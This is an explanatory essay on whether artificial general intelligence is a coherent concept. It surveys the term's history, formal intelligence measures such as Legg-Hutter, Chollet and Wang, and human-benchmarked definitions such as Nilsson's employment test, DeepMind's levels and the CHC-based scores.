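# Whether artificial general intelligence is a coherent concept, and whether useful machines must be minds or persons

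## The terms, and three questions that are often confused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do a wide range of tasks at or near human level. People disagree about how wide the range must be and how close to human level the machine must come. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as translating text or playing chess. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and several of its rivals say they aim to build AGI, while some researchers hold that the term describes nothing anyone could build.

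Arguments about AGI tend to confuse three questions: whether the term makes sense, whether a machine that fit it would have to have a mind or be a person, and whether such machines are inevitable. Much of the confusion comes from the vocabulary.

### Where the phrase came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper written for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about an arms race between states with self-replicating factories, and saw artificial general intelligence as another route to the same danger. The phrase meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud's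 examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Such systems need not resemble the brain or be "conscious", as long as they can replace people in these roles.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel arrived at the same phrase independently. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel expected that title to cause a quarrel, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel recalls not loving the phrase much and learning of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) dates the term to the mid-20th century. The ambition does date from then, but on present evidence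 the phrase is more recent.

In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that a main goal of the name was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators, and that many researchers at the time kept such ambitions quiet for fear of their reputations. Two outsiders give different accounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the name as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" because it implied that everybody else's research was frivolous. The name was thus partly a way to rally support from the beginning, which explains why nobody hurried to define it exactly, though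 it can still refer to something real.

### Strong AI and human-level AI

"Strong AI" is an older phrase with two quite different meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Weak AI was the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle objected only to the strong thesis. Later writers shifted the contrast a little. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, weak AI is the view that machines may act intelligently, and strong AI adds that the intelligence can be real.

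In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "strong" AI to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. This definition concerns ability, so a machine that could do everything a person can do would qualify even if it had no mind, which Searle's definition requires. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the phrase partly because Searle had already used it, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly insulting label for a system like Deep Blue, which plays chess well.

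The term "human-level AI" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and which tasks. A translation program may match a tourist with a phrasebook but fall well short of a court interpreter. The tasks have also changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and have a fight. According to Mitchell, when robots proved bad at manual tasks, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical work and covered only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Some recent definitions, according to Science News, include only the economically valuable part of that work. Each narrower definition makes human-level AI easier to achieve, even if the machines have not improved.

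"AGI" has sometimes stood for a phrase that specifies human level. The draft of *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap for the field, shortened the whole phrase "human-level artificial general intelligence" to "AGI". A reader who sees only the abbreviation cannot tell whether human level is part of its meaning.

### Breadth and level

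A machine's breadth and its level of ability are independent. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates this with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from large quantities of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate, yet people could give them almost any kind of request. "Narrow" therefore does not mean "weak", and Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks.

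Whether AGI already exists can depend entirely on whether a speaker means breadth alone or also human-level performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". That is defensible if AGI requires only breadth. Anyone who thinks AGI must also perform at human level will reject the claim, though they may agree with him on every fact about the models. At the other extreme, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that imagines future wars, treats AGI as another word for superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant domain, so a machine that only equalled a competent adult at everything would not qualify.

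Breadth is also ambiguous, because a system may be broad in what it can already do or in what it can learn to do. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, emphasizes acquiring new skills efficiently and carrying knowledge from one setting to another. A program with a thousand fixed skills and no capacity to learn would be broad by a count of its skills but would fall far short of IEEE's standard. "General intelligence" ordinarily means the ability to perform, or learn to perform, many different kinds of task.

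### Understanding, consciousness, agency and personhood

Neither breadth nor level settles whether a machine has a mind. That question requires four more terms, which people often use as if they always applied together.

To understand something is to grasp what it means, not just to produce the right response. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, but understands them less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He also accepts that some cases are doubtful, but his argument needs only clear ones, such as his adding machine, which gets its sums right and understands nothing. That example is enough to show that whether something gets the right answer and whether it understands are separate questions.

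Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be a conscious being. A conscious being can experience something without understanding it. For example, somebody listening to a radio play in a language they have never learned hears every syllable, perhaps with pleasure, but has no idea what is going on.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions. A chess program does this when it picks a series of moves that lead towards checkmate and adjusts them as its opponent replies. An observer can see this from the moves without deciding whether the program feels anything. Agency in this sense implies neither consciousness nor personhood.

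A person, finally, is a being that can hold rights and bear responsibility, usually because it can act on reasons. A cat feels pain and stalks birds, so it is conscious and it is an agent. Nobody puts it on trial for killing a robin. One may think that cats have some rights and still see that blame would be out of place, since a cat cannot weigh the reasons against killing. (Companies are persons in law, but that is a status which legislatures and courts confer for their own purposes.)

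These cases show only that the questions are distinct. It might still be true that no machine could do the full range of human work without understanding it, or without being an agent. Many people believe something like this, but they need an argument for it, because it does not follow from the definitions alone.

### The three questions

The dispute involves three separate questions. The first is whether AGI is a coherent concept, that is, whether the term names something definite enough for a machine to have or lack. The second is whether a useful machine must be a mind or a person, that is, whether a machine that does people's work must also understand it, have experiences, or hold rights and responsibilities. The third is whether human-level machine intelligence is inevitable or merely possible.

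Some answers to these questions strictly imply others. Whatever is inevitable is possible, and nothing self-contradictory is possible, so a proof that the concept of AGI is self-contradictory would also refute the claim that AGI is coming. Little else follows automatically. Something can be coherent and even feasible without being inevitable. A tunnel under the Bering Strait, for example, is a clear idea, and engineers could perhaps dig one, but that doesn't mean anyone ever will.

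Even if the concept of AGI failed and everyone stopped using the term, one could still ask whether a machine could run Gubrud's mine, fly the airplane and plan the battle, whether it would have to understand what it was doing, and whether somebody is bound to build it. One would have to write out the tasks instead of saying "AGI", which is tedious.

The question about minds can be separated in the same way. Searle argues that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, and he imagines a case in which the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If Searle is right, something important is missing in that case, but the answers are just as useful. His argument also has no bearing on whether anyone will build such a system.

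Gubrud's paper is a useful check on these distinctions because he takes a position on each point separately. His working definition of AGI is based on the jobs such a system could take over and does not require it to be conscious. He says only that AGI "may be developed" in the early 21st century. Leaving consciousness out of the definition does not show that a machine could do those jobs without consciousness, just as defining a perpetual motion machine as one that needs no fuel does not show that one could be built.

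Critics can confuse the questions as easily as enthusiasts can. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object that technology executives and investors describe AGI as if it were inevitable, and that the term is a "vague signifier". Both objections may be sound, but the term's vagueness does little by itself to undermine the claim of inevitability, just as middle age arrives even though it has no exact first day.

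### Four complaints behind the word "incoherent"

People who call AGI incoherent make different objections, and what they need to show depends a good deal on the objection.

The most serious objection to the concept is that it contradicts itself, as "the largest whole number" does. This would be a difficulty if "general" meant able to solve every problem, since there are problems that no computer program can solve. The computer scientist Pei Wang, who maintains a long-running introduction to the field, replies that no AGI project has aimed at that. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes an early statement that such a system has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Taken strictly, even that is too strong. Goertzel more safely holds that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, though some systems are more general than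 others. A contradiction in the idea of total generality would not affect this comparative idea.

A much milder complaint is that the boundary is vague. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2024 that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year AGI arrived. But a vague term can still have clear cases, as "bald" does. A pocket calculator is not an AGI, and a machine that outdid every person at every task would be one. Anyone who needs a sharper line for a law or a contract can draw one, though it will be somewhat arbitrary.

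Some critics have a deeper worry, that "general intelligence" might cover a bundle of abilities with no common core, just as "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "There’s no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. However, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a single "g factor". If Gopnik is right, a machine could still have all of these abilities and do all the work that calls for them, but there would be no single quantity that it could have more of than people do.

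The trouble may instead be that speakers use one word for several things. In OpenAI's charter, the term means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The readings Wang collects include a system that can solve whatever people can solve, and one that can solve every problem a computer could in principle solve. This is different from vagueness, since the last reading is mathematically exact and still conflicts with OpenAI's. Hanna and Bender make both criticisms, that the term lacks a precise meaning and that its definitions vary with the interests of those who offer them. Where speakers mean different things, the remedy is for each to say what they mean, but they do not always do so. When Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither specified a definition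 or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out.

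## Formal definitions of intelligence that make no reference to humans

One way to find out whether "general intelligence" is self-contradictory is to try to define it exactly. Several researchers have proposed definitions that could apply to a dog, a robot or an alien as well as a person, but they disagree about what to measure. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose success in many environments, François Chollet chose efficient learning, and Pei Wang chose adaptation with insufficient knowledge and time.

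### Success in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from psychologists' and other experts' definitions of human intelligence. They condensed these into one idea, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of it mathematically.

In their model, an environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, somebody tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Almost any game or puzzle fits this pattern. The agent can be anything that turns a history of observations and rewards into actions, including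 a person pressing buttons.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
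- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. It halves with each extra bit of complexity.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A string of a trillion binary digits generated by coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

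The weights are there because E is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and they appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Somebody who has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. (The unequal weights also keep the measure clear of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same.)

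Suppose the only environments were a guessing game, a maze and a card game, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. Real environments would need much longer programs.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Card game | 10 | about 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.231 | 0.182 |

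A's total is 0.25 × 0.9 plus 0.0625 × 0.1, or about 0.231. B's is 0.125 + 0.056 + 0.001, or about 0.182. So A is more intelligent, although B does far better in two of the three environments. B's perfect record in the card game adds less than a thousandth of a point. With only three environments, one simple environment can decide the result. In the full sum, an agent can approach the maximum only by doing well in nearly all the simple environments.

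Nobody can do this calculation for the real measure, because E is infinite and K cannot be computed. Finding K would require running every program shorter than the best one known to see whether any gives the same result. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate of K, but there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest.

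AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. This requires computing K, which no computer can do, so AIXI cannot be run.

### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for drawing mazes can describe a maze briefly. Legg and Hutter call the chosen language (strictly, a universal Turing machine) the reference machine. Suppose a different reference machine swapped the complexities of the guessing game and the maze, so that the maze had 2 bits and the guessing game 4. The agents would behave as before, but A's score would fall to 0.081 and B's would rise to 0.257, making B the more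 intelligent by this measure.

This dependence is harmless for many purposes. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. If that program has a billion bits, a few thousand more hardly matter. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is an exponent, so each extra bit halves a weight, and in the example two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

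Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if the choice is unrestricted. They allowed any set of weights that gives every environment a positive weight and sums to at most 1.

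One of their proofs starts from the first action that AIXI would take under the original weights. They imagine an environment that gives no reward from then on if an agent takes that action, and the maximum reward if it takes any other. Suppose this environment gets 1023/1024 of the weight, and the old weights are scaled down to share the rest. If AIXI still uses the original weights to choose its actions, it scores at most 1/1024, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1023/1024. Yet the change is equivalent to adding only ten bits to the complexity of each old environment.

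They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. A rule that excluded contrived machines might fix the measure, but they report that nobody has found such a rule. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate into a standard one would still leave somebody to choose the standard. The formula is consistent, but its rankings can mean very little until somebody picks a reference machine, and there is no known mathematical way to pick one.

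*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter are right that any weighting of infinitely many environments must favour some over others, but this does not mean it must favour those with short programs.

### Efficiency in learning

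Universal intelligence depends only on results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that a machine can get good results without much intelligence if its designers write the solution into it or give it so much training data that it rarely meets anything new.

Chess is his main example. In the 1970s many people thought that playing chess well required the whole range of human reasoning. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but researchers learned little about human thought from it and could use the program only for similar board games. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game, but poor evidence in a machine, because somebody else may have done the learning.

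Large amounts of practice can mislead in the same way. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of the public getting to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from the training. In outline, his formula is:

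Intelligence = average over the tasks of [value × skill × expected (difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The scope is the set of tasks, and a task's value is how much the person measuring cares about it. Skill is the level the system must reach. Priors are the share of a solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, and a lesson that a slow learner has to repeat counts each time. Difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet calculates these shares using Kolmogorov complexity.

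Chollet illustrates difficulty with points on a line. The training data are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is to answer "true" for anything above zero, but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the answer right. Chollet argues that the shortest program that fits past data may discard information needed for future cases. The example counts against the view that intelligence is largely a matter of applying Occam's razor.

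In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The quick one needs experience of 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 1. The slow one needs 1.1, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5. The slow learner is therefore half as intelligent on this task, although a test of their final skill would not distinguish them.

Nothing in the formula refers to people, and one could apply it to the tasks an octopus faces. Chollet nevertheless wants researchers to use human tasks, because he thinks they cannot yet meaningfully assess any others. He does not claim to have found the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in learning, but agrees that such efficiency is a sign of it. That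 seems fair, since an old judge who learns slowly but decides hard cases well is intelligent in an ordinary sense that the formula largely misses.

### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficient knowledge and resources means that the system is finite, so it has to ration its memory and computing power. It also works in real time, so new tasks may arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. Finally, it is open, so it cannot refuse a task just because it wasn't prepared for that kind of task.

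Adapting, in this sense, means using past experience to predict the future, and limited resources to meet unlimited demands. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. Fixed abilities are often better. A program that sorts names alphabetically has no intelligence by this definition, and giving it any would be a waste of effort in a world that never changed.

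Wang objects that Legg and Hutter ignore limits on resources. AIXI in effect examines every possibility and picks the best, which most people would not call an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter reply that efficiency is a separate matter. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They have a point about the everyday meaning of "intelligent", but Wang is interested in how to build such systems, and every real system has limited resources.

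Wang's other objection is weaker. He says that in their model an agent's actions can change only its rewards, not its environment. The environment's rules are fixed, but what happens under them can depend on everything the agent has done.

A difficulty with Wang's own definition is that adaptation depends on the attempt, not the outcome. If the future is unlike the past, a system's adjustments may make things worse and still count as adaptive. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

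### A chess engine, a lookup table and a child

Deep Blue does badly on all three definitions. It gets high reward at chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that records its observations, actions and rewards, usually repeats whatever has brought the best rewards, and acts at random a tenth of the time. The learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but it ranks higher because it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

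Chollet attributes the intelligence behind Deep Blue to its engineers. When an engine instead learns chess from its own games, the training procedure may have some intelligence, and the finished player is its product. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, calls a system "instinctive" if it always gives the same solution to the same problem, as a conventional chess engine does.

A giant lookup table divides them. Imagine a table that lists an action for every possible history up to a certain length. Leike and Hutter show that if the table copies AIXI's choices for enough steps, its score comes as close as one likes to AIXI's, because in their version of the measure distant rewards count for very little. With four possible signals from the environment at each step, a table for just 20 steps needs over a trillion entries. Nobody could work out what to put in them either, since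 no computer can run AIXI. But the table is a possible object, and its universal intelligence is nearly perfect. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. If a system works well in a huge range of environments, they do not care how it does so. (The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent.)

The same table scores close to zero on Chollet's definition. It contains the whole solution from the start, so its priors are about 1 and the remaining difficulty is about 0. Wang would also exclude the table, because his definition requires a system to work with insufficient knowledge and the table already contains every answer. This reason is less obvious because the table lists a different action for each history, so it does respond to experience and might seem from the outside to adapt very well.

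A child who learns a new card game in ten minutes and is soon beating her parents scores high on Chollet's formula, because she has turned a little experience into a new skill. Wang writes that the faster-adapting of two otherwise equal systems is more intelligent, so she does well by that standard too. Her universal intelligence is much harder to guess. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they think a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for the human senses. The child would presumably score well below the giant table on this measure.

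The disagreement about the table would hardly matter if such tables existed, because a machine with a good answer for every situation would never need to learn. But designers can't prepare a real system for every situation. Its record on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones, so Chollet and Wang's question about how it learns matters in practice.

### Consistency and measurement

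Legg and Hutter's formula shows that general ability can have a consistent definition. Once a reference machine is chosen, every term has a definite value and the total cannot exceed 1, so any two agents' scores can be compared. There is therefore no contradiction in calling one system more generally capable than another, even across every computable environment. However, nobody can determine the exact scores.

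Legg and Hutter defend their definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. No finite number of tests can prove that a sequence is random in this sense, yet the definition is better than "passes these ten tests", because somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed all ten. Likewise, they argue, researchers should define intelligence in the strongest form and then look for better tests.

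They propose to approximate the score by generating environments at random and weighting an agent's results by the length of each program. This would require replacing K with a related quantity that also accounts for running time and that a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a quantity in the C-Test, in which the subject continues sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People have taken the test, with plausible results, but it covers only prediction and related puzzles, not action. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe a practical test as "not straightforward" to build because the measure is only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the true value but may never reach it. Anyone building such a test must also make choices that the original definition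 was supposed to avoid, such as which environments to sample and how long to run them.

Chollet's measure has the same problem with Kolmogorov complexity. Applying the measure also requires knowing what the system contained at the start and everything relevant that it learned from. An outsider cannot know this about a commercial model whose training data are secret. In practice, Chollet recommends fixing the prior knowledge that a test assumes and setting tasks that the developers have not seen.

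*A General Theory of Intelligence* ranks a system among comparable systems instead of giving it an absolute score. Wang acknowledges that some pairs of systems therefore cannot be compared. Wang also doubts that a fixed set of problems can test machine intelligence, because someone could build a machine that does well on those problems but cannot learn anything else.

All three definitions treat intelligence as a matter of degree, and none sets a level at which a machine becomes generally intelligent. Chollet explicitly denies that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks.

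## Definitions that take human beings as the standard

Most people who argue about AGI compare the machine with people instead of using a formula. This is easier than calculating a Kolmogorov complexity, but they still have to decide which people the machine must match, and at what. Some choose paid work, and others choose the mental abilities that psychologists test.

### Paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer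 programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine that could only type would fail. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article *What is AGI?* (2013), he later required only the potential to automate jobs. A machine able to do a hotel receptionist's job would therefore count even if the hotel kept its human receptionist because the guests liked her.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because it requires machines to do better than people, but looser because it requires this only for "most" work. The charter does not specify how to measure "most". An economy might have 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $200,000 each, all working the same hours. A machine that outperformed only the cleaners would cover 60 percent of the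 work by hours and 13 percent by pay.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different wording, defining AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A brilliant system without a body could meet that description and still be unable to clean a hotel room. The charter may also matter less than it did, since heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles, published in April 2026, focus less on AGI and more on the present.

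When jobs change, the result of an economic definition depends on which list of jobs it uses. Suppose that people did 100 kinds of job in 2005, that machines learn to do 60 of them, and that the workers move into 60 new kinds that machines cannot yet do. Machines can then do 60 percent of the jobs on the 2005 list but none of the jobs people do now, because employers hire people only for what machines cannot do. If the list is kept up to date, machines could take over jobs for a century without getting any closer to meeting the definition, whereas with the old list they could meet it by mastering work that nobody needs any more. The charter has the same problem because prices change. People once earned a living by doing calculations by hand, but calculation is now so cheap that it hardly counts as economically valuable work.

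A machine can also make a job unnecessary without being able to do it. Email replaced much of the work of letter carriers, though a mail server cannot carry a letter to a house. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what people did. Falling employment in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that machines have the abilities of the people who worked in it.

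One remedy is to test whether a machine can learn a job. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs several days of work at a computer. The machine might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way, and it passes if it does as well as a skilled person. The judge can choose a newly invented job, so the test need not go out of date, but it leaves out the manual work on Nilsson's list.

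### Levels of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) review nine definitions, including OpenAI's. They object to defining AGI by economic value, which may not capture artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. Economic value also depends on deployment, which laws or ethical concerns may prevent even when a machine is capable. They propose instead a grid of performance levels against breadth, with examples from September 2023.

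| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | An online service that passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
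| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging" because they were weaker at most other tasks.

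The grid settles some disputes by placing each side's definition at a different level. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI fits level 1, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits level 4. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

"Competent" is a more demanding standard than it sounds, because the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. The standard for translating Japanese, for example, excludes people who don't know the language. A Competent AGI would translate, do accounting and program at least as well as the average person who does those things. No human being can match that standard across most skilled cognitive tasks, so a machine that is only human-level at each task may be superhuman in its range.

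Morris and colleagues measure what a system does rather than how it does it, so an AGI on their definition need not be conscious or understand things as people do. They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and the second is easier to answer and more important for predicting the machine's effects. Researchers have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, so they could not apply a definition that required consciousness. Language models have also succeeded without learning as people do, which suggests that imitating the brain is unnecessary.

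Chollet would object that a machine might owe its performance to its designers or to enormous amounts of practice. Morris and colleagues partly meet this objection by including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help among the tasks. A tester can check these abilities by their results, without looking inside the machine. But a large enough version of the lookup table from the previous section could pass any test of performance.

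The larger gap is that Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count, whether some are compulsory, or what proportion a machine must master, though they expect the proportion to be very high and probably below 100 percent. A tester can show that a machine has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, but showing that it has reached one requires an agreed list. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. A system that can do half of all office work does not clearly fit either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several degrees in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

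### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues supply a list of tasks. They require an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They reject economic definitions because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major human intelligence tests now draw on. Psychologists developed it from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with a list of 16 broad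 abilities, dropped six that were physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, and formed ten from the rest. Each of the ten contributes a tenth of the total score, and 100 percent means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 60 | 100 |
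| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 40 |
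| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 30 | 30 |
| Average | | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Users could partly make up for this by pasting in the relevant information each time, as a person with amnesia can carry a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is.

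These scores do not describe the models of December 2026. *A minimal dynamical model*, which appeared in November 2026, still takes its figures for a frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues. Anyone can grade a newer system, though, because the definition describes tasks instead of giving one fixed set of questions. For the same reason, two graders may give different scores.

The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and so is the division into ten. The list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas they count it as two. Merging the two again would leave nine abilities and raise GPT-5's average from 57 to 61. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with a structure that its proponents did not invent for the purpose of judging AI, but finds that the weights, the adaptation of human tests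 and the way of combining scores remain discretionary. (Kevin McGrew, who compiled the list of 16, is also one of the co-authors, so the structure is not wholly independent of them.)

### Averages that hide a zero

Averaging hides which abilities a machine lacks, and this is a more serious problem than the weights. A machine that scores 100 on five abilities and 0 on the other five has the same average, 50, as a machine that scores 50 on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall and still be unable to store any new long-term memories, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

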